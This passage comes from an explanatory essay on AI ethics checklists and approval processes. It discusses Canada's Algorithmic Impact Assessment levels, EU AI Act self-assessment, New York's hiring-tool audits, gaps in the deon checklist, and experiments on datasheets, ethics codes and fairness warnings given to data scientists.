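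Rank also affected what people wanted from the list. According to the consultant, executives at client companies cared about fairness, middle managers cared more about performance figures, and many young data scientists mainly wanted to build the most accurate model. The executives could stop a release but were furthest from the work. If this pattern is common, a middle manager may be the worst person to give approval, even when choosing one is convenient.

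Some teams avoid the question of ownership by adding fairness to a review that already has an owner. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023), a study of 23 practitioners from 17 companies, people who lacked time and resources for fairness work attached it to existing requirements such as privacy assessments, though they worried that this compromised the work. A participant in the 2024 study favoured the same approach because staff were tired of reviews. A major advantage is that a privacy review can often already delay a product. But a privacy lawyer may approve the bank's model because it uses no unnecessary data, without checking whom it refuses.

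### Canada: a score that chooses the approver

A government can settle by rule what these teams had to negotiate. Canada has done so for federal departments that use automated systems to make or support decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Before putting such a system into use, a department must complete the questionnaire described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its users include the federal police and the departments for employment, transport and veterans, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024).

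The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The risk questions include whether a decision is reversible, what data the system uses and whether it can explain its outputs. The questions about measures cover consultation, data quality, privacy and ways to appeal. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for measures deducts 15% from its risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system is assigned.

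The level determines who must approve the system. The table compares the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* with the draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). An assistant deputy minister is a senior civil servant, a deputy head runs the department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers.

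| Level | Score | Approval in the 2023 version | Approval in the 2024 draft | Who may make the final decision about a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Assistant deputy minister | The system |
| II | 26–50% | None | Assistant deputy minister | The system |
| III | 51–75% | Deputy head | Deputy head | Only a human |
| IV | 76–100% | Treasury Board | Treasury Board | Only a human |

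A completed assessment from Public Services and Procurement Canada lists "None" under "Approval for the system to operate". At every level, though, an assistant deputy minister, or someone else named by the deputy head, was responsible for completing and publishing the assessment. The draft proposed turning that responsibility into an approval. The Secretariat later updated the directive, as IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List* reported, and by May 2026 its page on the tool required departments to approve their assessments when reviewing them, as the draft had proposed.

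Tying approval to risk means ministers don't have to read about every minor system, and it answers the product manager's question about who decides. But a small difference in points can change what is required. Suppose a department scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, which is Level III. If it earns 61 of the 77 points for reducing risk, it misses the 80% mark and stays at Level III. If it earns 62, it deducts 15% from its risk score, which falls to 45%, or Level II. That one extra point removes the need for the deputy head's approval and for a human to make the final decision.

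Any scale with levels has edges like this, and rewarding departments for audit trails and appeals is sensible. The instruction to select the lowest-scoring option when an answer is unknown is harder to defend. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard that nobody can confirm. It has the opposite effect for questions about risk, because a department that doesn't know whether its system could harm people's health gets the same score as one that has established that it couldn't. A department that has looked less into its risks may therefore get a lower level.

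If a mistake of this kind puts a system at Level I, it may also escape review, because outside experts must review systems at Levels II to IV (Government of Canada, 2025) but not those at Level I. At the higher levels, the 2024 draft would have the expert review the assessment and its supporting documents as well as the system, which comes closer to checking whether the answers are true than a form can alone.

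As another safeguard, departments must post the final assessment on a public website, so a journalist or an applicant's lawyer can compare the answers with what the system does. They must also be ready to supply documentary evidence on request. The draft adds a duty to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrule the system, and to use those records to correct problems. At the bank, such a record would soon show whether Marsh's officers ever overturn a refusal.

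### When a Canadian sign-off runs out

Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, to confirm that the answers describe what they built. They then review it on a schedule they choose, and the reviews should be more frequent for systems at the higher levels or with many users.

A significant change also calls for a new assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples, such as using the system for a different service or a different group of people. Security patches don't count, nor does retraining that leaves the model's capabilities and functioning largely the same. This keeps the paperwork manageable, but retraining can widen the gap between groups, so a department would have to run the fairness test to learn whether it needed to redo the assessment.

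The form applies only to systems within the directive's scope, which excludes research and test systems but includes any pilot that affects real people, even a small one. Programs that only apply a fixed legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, are exempt. Programs that score or summarise applications for an officer are covered, so a department can't avoid the form by having a human click "approve" at the end. The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the guide's estimate. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, whose decisions affect nearly every adult in the country.

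A department that can't meet a requirement can apply for an exception. It has to explain why it can't, get approval from the assistant deputy minister and its chief information officer, and send the request to a government-wide review board. This is stricter than the bank's exception field, where the same person can approve the item and the exception.

The 2023 directive allowed the Treasury Board to impose any measure available under the Financial Administration Act on departments that did not comply. The 2024 draft drops the section on consequences and roughly replaces it with a requirement that departments send the Secretariat an approved summary of how a system is fair, effective and transparent before putting it into use. The draft doesn't require departments to wait for a reply before launching. These documents don't report how many systems the approvals have stopped or changed, so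 the only evidence for Canada's approval process is its design.

Australia is introducing a similar duty. The Digital Transformation Agency's December 2025 policy requires federal agencies to start AI impact assessments for the uses the policy covers by 15 December 2026.

### Europe: signing for yourself

The European list, ALTAI, is voluntary, so a company can dislike its own answers and launch anyway without telling anyone.

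The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is binding, but it relies heavily on companies to assess themselves. It classes models that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which would include the bank's model. The bank would have to check the model against requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight, then sign a declaration that it meets them. For most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, including credit, no outside body has to examine the system first.

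The signature matters more than a tick in ALTAI because the authorities can later demand the documents, fine the company, and order it to correct or withdraw the system. A substantial modification also requires a new assessment. Still, the company itself decides whether to release the system, and an outsider might not examine it until something has gone wrong.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems like the bank's.

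### New York: an audit with no pass mark

New York City went further in one respect by requiring an outside audit. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor uses ratios to compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

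The city's law can stop an employer from using a tool that hasn't been audited, but it doesn't set a ratio that the tool has to reach. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although laws against discrimination still apply.

Many employers may never have an audit done. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets each employer decide whether its own tool does. The paper is named after the problem this creates for outsiders, who can't tell whether an employer with no published audit ignored the law, had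 no such tool, or decided its tool didn't count.

Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been good, but employers with poor results also had a reason to conclude that the law didn't apply to them. So the published figures are a weak guide to hiring tools in general.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

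## What do checklists miss?

A sign-off covers only the items on the list, so a bank can complete them all and still overlook a problem that nobody wrote down. That is a flaw in the particular list, and somebody can fix it by adding the missing question. Other failures come from the way people use a list, such as ticking every box on the morning of a release. Critics also argue that some ethical work can't be done with any list, even one with good questions and careful users. These three complaints call for different remedies.

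### Gaps in deon's 21 questions

Deon's default list is short enough to check for gaps question by question, but this requires a set of concerns from another source. *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) names several harms that software for measuring fairness leaves out, including systems that nobody should build, the environmental impact of training models, and poor working conditions for the people who label data. The table adds three more concerns and gives the closest question in deon for each.

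| Concern | Closest question in deon | What a team could still overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build the system at all | Unintended use | Harm from the use the team intends |
| Environmental cost | None | The electricity needed to train and run the model |
| The labour behind the data | Informed consent | The pay and conditions of the people who label the data |
| Models bought from others | Fairness across groups | What the supplier tested, and whether it has changed the model since |
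| Accessibility | Communicating limitations | Whether disabled people can use the finished service |
| Challenging a decision | Redress | Whether a refused applicant can appeal to anyone |

DrivenData can partly defend the first gap. It wrote the list for issues on which data scientists have "particular responsibility and perspective", and whether to build a system may not be one of them. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues, 2020) divides responsibility in a similar way. In its example of a care robot for elderly people, society settles whether such robots are acceptable, management decides whether to build one, a project team chooses what it should be able to do, and developers work out how to implement each feature. A developer who thinks someone higher up has missed a serious problem has a duty to ask about it, but doesn't make the decision.

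This defence doesn't apply to the other gaps, because data scientists often help decide how large a model to train, which firm labels the data, and whether to buy a model or build one.

The labour gap has already caused a public dispute. Writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, David Gray Widder describes how OpenAI denied responsibility for the low pay and poor conditions of workers who filtered traumatic content for ChatGPT, saying it had outsourced the work to a subcontractor. Widder compares this with Nike, which at first said the same about sweatshops. Deon requires a real case of harm for every new checklist question. A published account of the ChatGPT workers' conditions would probably meet that requirement, so anyone could propose a question about labour.

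DrivenData also replies more generally that deon is "not meant to be the only ethical checklist" and that teams should write their own for particular concerns. This is reasonable because general-purpose lists can be too vague to use, as Madaio and colleagues point out, and a list that tried to cover everything would soon approach the 46 questions that Patil and colleagues thought too many.

But the reply works better for some gaps than for others. A hospital will think of patients' records without deon. Energy use and data labellers' pay come up in many projects but are rarely any one team's concern, so few teams will write questions about them. Questions about both belong on the default list. The gym, whose cancellation model is small, could mark the energy question "N/A" in a few seconds.

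Deon's gaps are fairly typical. In *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*, Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena (2024) screened 4,284 documents and analysed 17 reviews of practical tools for AI ethics. The tools most often addressed fairness, transparency, privacy, explainability and accountability, and more of them were for design and development than for later stages. Few helped with monitoring a system after launch, which deon does cover. Kijewski and colleagues attribute the narrow range to companies and universities making most of the tools. That is plausible, although only three of the 17 reviews reported who had made the tools.

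### Dual use: a gap that researchers noticed

In *Thorny Roses*, language technology researchers Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) complained that existing AI ethics checklists did not cover dual use, and they proposed questions to fill the gap. They define dual use as the malicious reuse of research or software developed without harmful intent. For example, a government might take a program that sorts customer complaints by topic and use it to sort its citizens' private messages. The definition excludes accidental harms, such as gender bias in a translation system, and systems whose main purpose is already harmful.

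This claim was too broad if applied to all checklists. In 2018, Patil and colleagues had included a question about attack and abuse, deon has one on unintended use and abuse, and even the Microsoft checklist that Kaffee and colleagues give as an example has an item on hostile uses. Kaffee and colleagues were mainly concerned with the forms that researchers complete for conferences, and they wanted those forms to include separate questions about dual use.

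To write those questions, they surveyed people in the field between April and June 2022, and 48 of the 256 participants finished. Of those 48, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Nearly a third took no steps to prevent misuse. People who care about misuse were more likely to finish such a survey, so the field as a whole may well have been doing less to prevent it.

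The result was eight questions. Five are about the work, and cover whether the researchers have stated its intended use and whether anyone could use it for surveillance, military purposes, oppressing a group or manipulating people. The other three are about prevention, and cover help from the researchers' institution, ethics training and approval by an ethics board. A researcher whose university offers no ethics training can only answer "no" to that question, so some of the answers depend on the university.

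The new questions have gaps too. Survey participants had named crime as a danger, but Kaffee and colleagues left it out as too broad, so a tool that writes convincing emails for fraudsters would have to fall under manipulation. Almost any program that analyses text could help with surveillance, so many honest researchers will have to answer "yes" to the surveillance question. None of the eight questions covers how likely the misuse is or whether to withhold the work.

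Computational linguistics conferences now address misuse. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) includes it in its research checklist among the risks that authors should note. ACL Rolling Review, which runs paper reviewing for the association's conferences, tells authors to "consider dual use" and mentions safeguards such as restricting access to a model. Its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* list failure to discuss harmful applications as a possible problem with a paper.

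It isn't clear whether Kaffee and colleagues' work led to any of this. ACL Rolling Review also uses "dual use" more broadly, to include harm from technology that works correctly and is used as intended, which Kaffee and colleagues exclude. The gap has narrowed, but ACL Rolling Review covers the issue with a prompt in its general guidance on risk, not with the eight proposed questions.

ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that accepted papers would include their completed checklists, starting with that conference, so readers can now see how authors responded. This should make thoughtless answers more embarrassing, but Jinnath and Zhao found many of them at the same conference.

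### A tick beside an open question

Adding questions to a checklist won't help if the problem is that it treats ethics as something a team can finish or pass. In a post on a Princeton University blog, Zimmermann and Zevenbergen argue that a checklist implies a one-off review, after which developers can move on without further ethical concerns. They also dislike the phrase "ethical AI", because it suggests that a system either is ethical or isn't. They see ethics as reasoning about what to do, which has to continue as new problems appear.

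Suppose the bank adopts the equal opportunity gap as its test, passes, and truthfully ticks "Have we tested for fairness?" Nothing in the record shows that the bank chose this test over equal approval rates, which some refused applicants would have preferred.

The complaint about one-off reviews is the weaker part of the argument, because a team that never returns to its list is using it badly. Patil and colleagues wanted teams to repeat their list before each release, and a sign-off can expire, as it does at the bank. The lists themselves also change. Zimmermann and Zevenbergen criticised a 2018 draft from the European Commission's expert group that had ten fixed goals, but ALTAI, which the group published later, has seven headings.

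The complaint about yes-or-no answers is harder to address. Prégent and Grinbaum try to do so by making conflict between values a separate step in their training. After participants choose measures, they look for cases where one measure undermines another. For instance, detailed audit logs make an organisation more accountable but put more personal data at risk. Participants then look for an alternative or justify the trade-off, and the trainers do not expect them to resolve every conflict. This is a real improvement on ticking boxes, but groups reach this step only if they have time left at the end of a 90-minute exercise.

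It would also help if the bank asked a question that nobody can answer with a tick, such as "Which definition of fairness did we choose, who would do better under another one, and who made the decision?" So this objection holds for a great many existing lists, but mostly as a criticism of their wording. Yes-or-no questions still suit settled matters, such as whether the software has an off switch.

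### Harm that falls between teams

Engineers divide large programs into modules, self-contained parts that people can work on without knowing the details of the rest. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) argue that engineers tend to divide responsibility the same way. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI, from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought that dealing with it was someone else's job.

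Participants' views of who was responsible depended on their own place in the development process. One compared the work to making a machine that makes pipes, which somebody else then turns into gun barrels. Another had built translation demos from open-source parts. The engineer did not take full responsibility for the parts, because other people had written them, and expected whoever deployed the final service to deal with biased translations. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that program managers stood between the engineers and the users.

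Ethics forms fitted badly with the way work was divided. One engineer struggled with a privacy questionnaire because the answers about secure storage depended on the IT department. A user researcher had learned things from customers that the engineers did not know, but had no part in completing the ethics assessment. Some teams gave the paperwork to contractors. Widder and Nafus conclude that checklists assume the people completing them can see and control the whole system, when they can't.

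Suppose the bank buys its credit model from a supplier. The supplier tests the model with a cut-off score of 600 and finds an equal opportunity gap of three points, but the bank uses a cut-off of 700, at which the gap is eight points. The supplier can truthfully say that it tested for fairness, and the bank that it checked the supplier's certificate, even though neither has measured the gap that affects the bank's applicants.

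Later work describes the same problem. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor record-keeping makes it hard to find the point of failure or the party able to fix it. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine conditions that make AI unaccountable and discusses responsibility shared within an organisation and across several. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) repeats the point about engineers who answer only for the parts they control. Both 2026 papers cite Widder and Nafus for this, so they show that the argument is still current but add little independent evidence.

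Widder and Nafus's interviews are good evidence of how engineers see their responsibilities, but they don't show that checklists created the divisions of responsibility. Those divisions come from ordinary software practice and, as Widder and Nafus acknowledge, from the pursuit of profit. A checklist reflects the divisions that already exist in the company using it.

These gaps can be narrowed. Widder and Nafus suggest that each team could add what it knows to a model card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its uses and limits. Customers could routinely ask suppliers whether people had consented to the use of their data and whether the labellers were fairly paid. Engineers can also make misuse harder, even if they can't prevent it. One participant's team had removed parts of its tools that would have made it easy to turn a face-detection program into one that identifies people.

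Their most radical proposal is to give up the division of labour and build software with the people it will affect. In their example, a researcher and community health workers in North Carolina met weekly for 19 months and biweekly for another six to create a patient intake form. Few companies would pay for that, and it is hard to see how it could work for a tool with 10,000 customers.

A checklist can include questions about the boundaries between teams or companies, such as "What did our supplier test, and does that match how we use the model?" Deon would be better with such a question. But a question doesn't give anyone the authority to demand an answer from another team or company, so this objection applies to any checklist that one team completes alone.

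### Ticking instead of thinking

Some practitioners told Madaio and colleagues they worried that completing a checklist would replace thinking. Balayn and colleagues looked for a similar problem among users of fairness toolkits, software packages that calculate fairness measures and adjust models to score better on them. Their 30 participants had to explore whether a hospital could use a model to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Twenty already knew one of two toolkits. The other ten did the task without a toolkit, then had a tutorial and tried a similar task with one.

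The tutorial seemed to help. Before it, the ten newcomers did not readily think about fairness, and afterwards they discussed unfair outputs and how to reduce them. But 12 of the 30 participants calculated every measure the toolkit offered without considering what each one meant, and accepted the model if it reached certain values, which they had often picked arbitrarily. These 12 were six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine people with moderate experience of fairness and two of the 11 with the most.

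The groups are small, but these figures suggest that the people who most need a tool's help may also be the most likely to trust it too much.

Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that using a toolkit made participants think either more or less about wider harms, such as whether the hospital should have the model at all. The improvement among newcomers is uncertain because the interviewer asked them about harms throughout. One said that their perspective had changed "more after this discussion altogether" than after seeing the toolkit. A toolkit is also a set of programs, so people may behave differently with a list of questions.

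Conversation seems to have affected how participants chose fairness measures more than software did. All ten participants who had learned about fairness through contact with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose measures to suit the case. Half of those who had learned mainly from the code looked at every measure without reflecting on its meaning. People who already think critically may seek out such contact, so this doesn't prove that conversation made the difference, but it fits the view that a checklist works best as the start of a discussion.

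Examples can narrow people's thinking as well. Three participants had learned about energy use from a well-known paper on large language models and acknowledged the problem only for such models. A new deon question about environmental impact would need careful wording to avoid the same effect.

The review by Kijewski and colleagues offers little evidence of what checklists miss, because it examined tools and not the people who use them. It does show how little a completed tool may prove. One of the 17 reviews it covers found that none of the tools it examined came with information about how well they worked in practice, and another found that fewer than a third dealt directly with how to judge success. A company that tells customers it has completed such a list is therefore giving them an untested assurance. The 17 include the reviews by Morley and colleagues, Tidjon and Khomh, and Wong and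 colleagues, so some of this evidence repeats what those reviews found.

When people tick boxes without thinking, the fault is mainly in how the checklist is used, which a company can improve. It can have newcomers work through the list with someone experienced, and ask for reasons as well as answers. But a company that adopts a checklist to save time will be tempted to skip both.

### What a team has to argue out

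Gogoll and colleagues argue that ethical judgement is "a skill rather than a checklist" and that a team has to practise it. They mainly criticise codes of conduct, but their argument concerns values in general.

They use the example of an app that tracks people's location, for which both privacy and transparency matter. If the app is badly designed, its developers can improve both at once until they reach what economists call the efficiency frontier, where any further gain in one value reduces the other. The developers must then choose a point on that frontier, and the right choice depends on the app's purpose. Professional athletes might reasonably give up some privacy to help the fight against doping, but people who only want directions to their holiday destination should not have to. Developers can't settle either case by consulting a code that lists both values.

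Gogoll and colleagues expect engineers in this position to choose whichever value is cheapest to satisfy, or to follow their instincts and check the result against the ethics code at the end. A company can't send every hard question to a specialist either, because putting an ethicist on every team would cost too much and too few ethicists understand software. When people asked Google to remove information about them from its search results, some of the requests ended up with an engineer, who flagged them as bugs and in effect decided them without a final legal review.

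This argument applies less to a checklist than to a code of ethics, because a question like "Can applicants appeal within 30 days?" leaves very little open to interpretation. But someone had to choose 30 days and decide that the right to appeal was worth the cost, and the checklist can't show whether they chose well. Every checklist has this limit, even one with perfect questions and conscientious users.

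The gaps in a checklist are a poor reason to do without one. Without prompts, a team may spend its whole discussion on the one issue that its most talkative member knows about. Gogoll and colleagues propose a method called Ethical Deliberation in Agile Processes, in which the team identifies the values at stake, examines them and then applies them to the product. The middle step relies on set questions that prompt discussion, much like deon's, such as whether the team would want the same feature in all similar situations and whether its benefits outweigh its costs. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not test whether teams that deliberate make better decisions.

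Deliberation within a team also does not address harm that each team assumes is another's responsibility. The engineer with the translation demos could have discussed bias thoroughly with close colleagues and still concluded that it was the client's responsibility. To learn otherwise, they would have needed to include the client, or somebody who depends on the translations, in the discussion.

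## Do checklists change what developers do?

In a fair test of an ethics checklist, a company would have a randomly chosen half of its teams work through deon's questions, then compare what the two halves built. None of the six studies below tests deon or a similar list this way. In *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe their experiment as the first controlled one, to their knowledge, on ways of getting data scientists to work more responsibly. But at least one similar experiment came earlier, so their statement doesn't settle whether anyone has tested a checklist this way. Halme and colleagues came fairly close by comparing student teams with and without ECCOLA cards, but they measured the stories the students wrote, not any software.

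The six studies tested a questionnaire about a dataset, a code of ethics, warnings inside a program, a short text about discrimination and a fairness toolkit. Each of these shares some features with a checklist, and the questionnaire is the most similar.

### Answering questions about a dataset

A datasheet is a document in which a dataset's creators answer a set list of questions about it, such as why they collected the data, whether the people in it consented, and what nobody should use it for. Writing it is meant to make the creators reflect, and reading it is meant to help whoever uses the data next. Most of the questions are about facts and require written answers, while a checklist item usually requires only a tick.

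In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) gave all 51 questions to 14 practitioners on four teams at one large technology company. They asked each person to answer them about a dataset from their recent work, and interviewed everyone before and after.

The participants didn't connect the questions with fairness, harm or other "responsible AI" topics until the interviewers prompted them, sometimes more than once. Even a participant who had trained as the team's responsible AI contact listed other benefits first. Five participants gave some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks the dataset shouldn't be used for. Many answered the first part of a question and skipped the request to explain. Participants who got stuck typically didn't ask a colleague. One participant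 said, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

A few participants got more out of filling in the form. One called it thought-provoking and had started thinking about other datasets while doing it. Participants also wanted software to complete as much of the form as possible. This would save time, but the researchers point out that it would conflict with the aim of making people reflect.

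Heger and colleagues stress that their study did not evaluate datasheets. They gave participants every question in a 15-page document, although the inventors of datasheets recommend adapting the list, and they left out the guidance on when to answer each question. Ten of the 14 participants chose datasets that update continuously, which the questions weren't designed for. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether anyone handled data differently afterwards.

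It does show that competent people can answer a question about harm without noticing that it is about harm. Deon has a small advantage here, since a team that opens a file called `ETHICS.md` at least knows the questions are about ethics. The short answers are more worrying, because deon lets users answer with even less.

### Reading someone else's answers

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, studied people who receive a dataset and may or may not read its datasheet. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a problem with several ethical faults. In the problem, a chain of jewellery shops wants software that can find faces in images from its shops and later recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The engineers received 171 photographs to train it. About 71% showed men, and 89% showed people who appeared to be white.

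Boyd picked eleven of the engineers at random and also gave them a datasheet. Everyone worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed all of the engineers, starting with neutral questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
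| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The datasheet seems to have helped, but the groups are small. If it had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur about 15% of the time.

The details make the result a little more convincing. Four of the seven engineers raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. The other three were looking at the photographs or the problem description, which everybody had, and three out of 11 is close to the four out of 12 in the other group. One engineer skimmed much of the datasheet, joking that it had nothing to do with the task, then read that nobody had analysed how using the photographs would affect the people in them and said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

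We may learn more about checklists from Boyd's interview than from the datasheet. The direct question, whether the engineer had noticed any ethical or legal issues, would fit easily on a checklist. Eight of the engineers without a datasheet had raised no issues while working, but all eight named one by the end of the interview, five of them only after the direct question. The one person who never named an issue had a datasheet but didn't read it. So most of these engineers could recognise a problem, but either kept quiet about it or hadn't thought of it until somebody asked.

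That is encouraging for anyone who writes checklists, with two reservations. First, it is harder to ignore a researcher waiting for an answer than an empty checkbox. Second, the problem was easy to spot, because bias in facial recognition was already well known and the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. An engineer who can name that problem when asked might still miss a subtler one.

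Boyd also wrote the datasheet, using information from the people who had compiled the photographs and some invented details. Its answers were full and candid, whereas Heger's participants, left to themselves, often wrote one line or just "Yes". An engineer who received answers that short would have had much less to react to, so the benefit to readers depends on how diligently people write datasheets, even though the writers gain little from the work.

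### Reading a code of ethics

A code of ethics differs from a checklist because its readers have to work out what it requires in a given case. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined starting as lead developer at a new company. About half read that strong ethical standards were central to the company's culture. The others read that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) was central to it, and saw a brief version with a link to the full text. For each scenario, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

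The code made no detectable difference in any scenario, among either students or professionals. Some scenarios left little room for improvement. Given a choice between copying work data to a personal drive and staying late at the office, 84% of the professionals in both groups would have stayed late. But the code also had no detectable effect where opinion was divided. In a scenario about honesty towards a customer, 51% of the professionals who saw the code and 48% of those who did not picked the same option.

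This result is useful but narrow. The comparison group had also just read that ethics mattered to the company, so the study compares a code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. A larger sample might reveal a small effect. McNamara and colleagues tracked whether the students opened the code, and excluding two who had apparently not looked at it properly did not change the result. They had no such record for the professionals. They also measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do at work.

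The study is not evidence against checklists either. One scenario was about software that cheats on a test, but no participant saw a question like "Does our software behave differently when someone is testing it?" A checklist could include that question, which is much harder to overlook than a general duty to be honest.

The only notable difference was in the cheating scenario, which resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars cut pollution only when it detected an official test. Afterwards, 19 of the students mentioned the scandal. None of them had agreed to build the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.013). Only one professional mentioned the scandal. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics were willing to build the software, as were 21 of the 56 who didn't see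 it.

McNamara and colleagues suggest that familiar cases may influence developers more than codes do. If so, DrivenData's collection of real cases could be as valuable as deon's questions. But the researchers didn't randomly assign which students knew about the Volkswagen scandal. Students who follow the news may be more cautious in general, and a student who has just agreed to cheat has a reason not to mention the scandal.

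### Warnings early, late or never

An in-context notification is a warning that appears in a developer's tool when the developer is making a relevant choice. Unlike a checklist, it doesn't require an answer. Experiments with these warnings have a big advantage over the studies above because researchers can inspect the models people build.

*JupyterLab in Retrograde* (Harrison, Bryson and colleagues, 2024) introduces Retrograde, an extension for the notebook program JupyterLab. It traces data through the user's code and shows a note when, for example, a dataset includes race or gender, another column could stand in for either, or a model performs worse for one group.

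The researchers gave 51 data scientists about two hours to build a model that approves or refuses loans. Seventeen saw the notes throughout, 17 saw them only near the end, when choosing a final model, and 17 never saw them. Those who saw the notes late could still change earlier decisions.

| Number of participants, out of 17 | Notes throughout | Notes at the end | No notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used race or gender in the final model | 5 | 11 | 12 |
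| Used ZIP code in the final model | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| Deleted every row with missing data | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Described using race or gender as a problem | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Would not be comfortable seeing their model in real use | 11 | 13 | 8 |

(Deleting incomplete rows matters because the income figure was often missing for women with approved loans, so this quick fix removes successful women from the data.)

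The late notes made people uneasy but didn't lead them to change much. More people in that group than in any other had doubts about their model, yet 11 of them kept race or gender in it. One admitted they hadn't taken full account of the notes because "they only popped up at the end". Knowing about a problem didn't always lead people in the early group to fix it either. One participant kept the columns because they improved accuracy.

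Harrison and colleagues made no statistical comparisons because groups of 17 are too small to give them much power. If the notes had no effect, a gap as large as 5 versus 12 would arise roughly 4% of the time, and one as large as 5 versus 11 roughly 8%. The researchers looked at many outcomes, so a few gaps of this size are less surprising than they would be in a study with only one. However, several participants said they left out race and gender because of the notes, which suggests that the notes did have an effect.

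None of the 34 people who worked without early notes calculated, on their own initiative, how well their model performed for each group. Nearly everyone in the study had a degree or a job in computing, and discrimination in lending is a well-known problem. Some kind of prompt seems necessary, although a checklist question might have worked as well as a notification.

The notes also left people unsure what to do. Fourteen of the 17 who saw them throughout felt limited or stuck, compared with eight of those who saw none. Many wanted concrete instructions, which the researchers had mostly avoided because the right response depends on the case.

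### Why leaving out race doesn't make a model fair

Harrison's own data shows why the first row of that table isn't a score for fairness. The researchers invented the loan records to resemble those of a city with a history of redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. Their imaginary lender followed a fixed rule that didn't use race or gender directly. It approved 60% of white applicants and 13% of Black applicants, because race was related to income, ZIP code and the type of loan people asked for.

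For example, suppose two groups each have 100 qualified applicants. In group A, 80 live in the north of the city and 20 in the south, and in group B the numbers are reversed. The model is not given applicants' groups, but it has learned from past lending to treat the south as risky, and it approves 90% of qualified applicants from the north and 40% from the south.

```
Group A:  80 × 0.90  +  20 × 0.40  =  72 + 8   =  80 approved
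Group B:  20 × 0.90  +  80 × 0.40  =  18 + 32  =  50 approved
```

The equal opportunity gap, the difference between groups in the share of qualified people the model approves, is 30 percentage points. Removing the group label has not reduced it.

Something similar seems to have happened with Retrograde. The average gap between racial groups on this measure was 25 points among people who saw the notes throughout, 29 among those who saw them late, and 31 among those who never saw them. The improvement is small given how much the use of race and gender fell, and chance could easily produce it in groups of 17.

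The gap between racial groups shrank more when measured by F1 score, which combines how many of a model's approvals are correct with how many of the people it should approve are approved. The average gap was 0.33 without notes and 0.19 with notes throughout. Whether Retrograde led to fairer models depends partly on which measure one prefers.

Even an equal opportunity gap of zero would prove little, because "qualified" in this dataset means approved by the lender. A model that copied the lender's decisions perfectly would have no gap, but it would still approve 13% of Black applicants and 60% of white ones.

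There can be good reasons, including legal ones, to leave race out of a model. But the number of columns people removed mainly shows whether they responded to a warning about columns.

### A warning and a chart together

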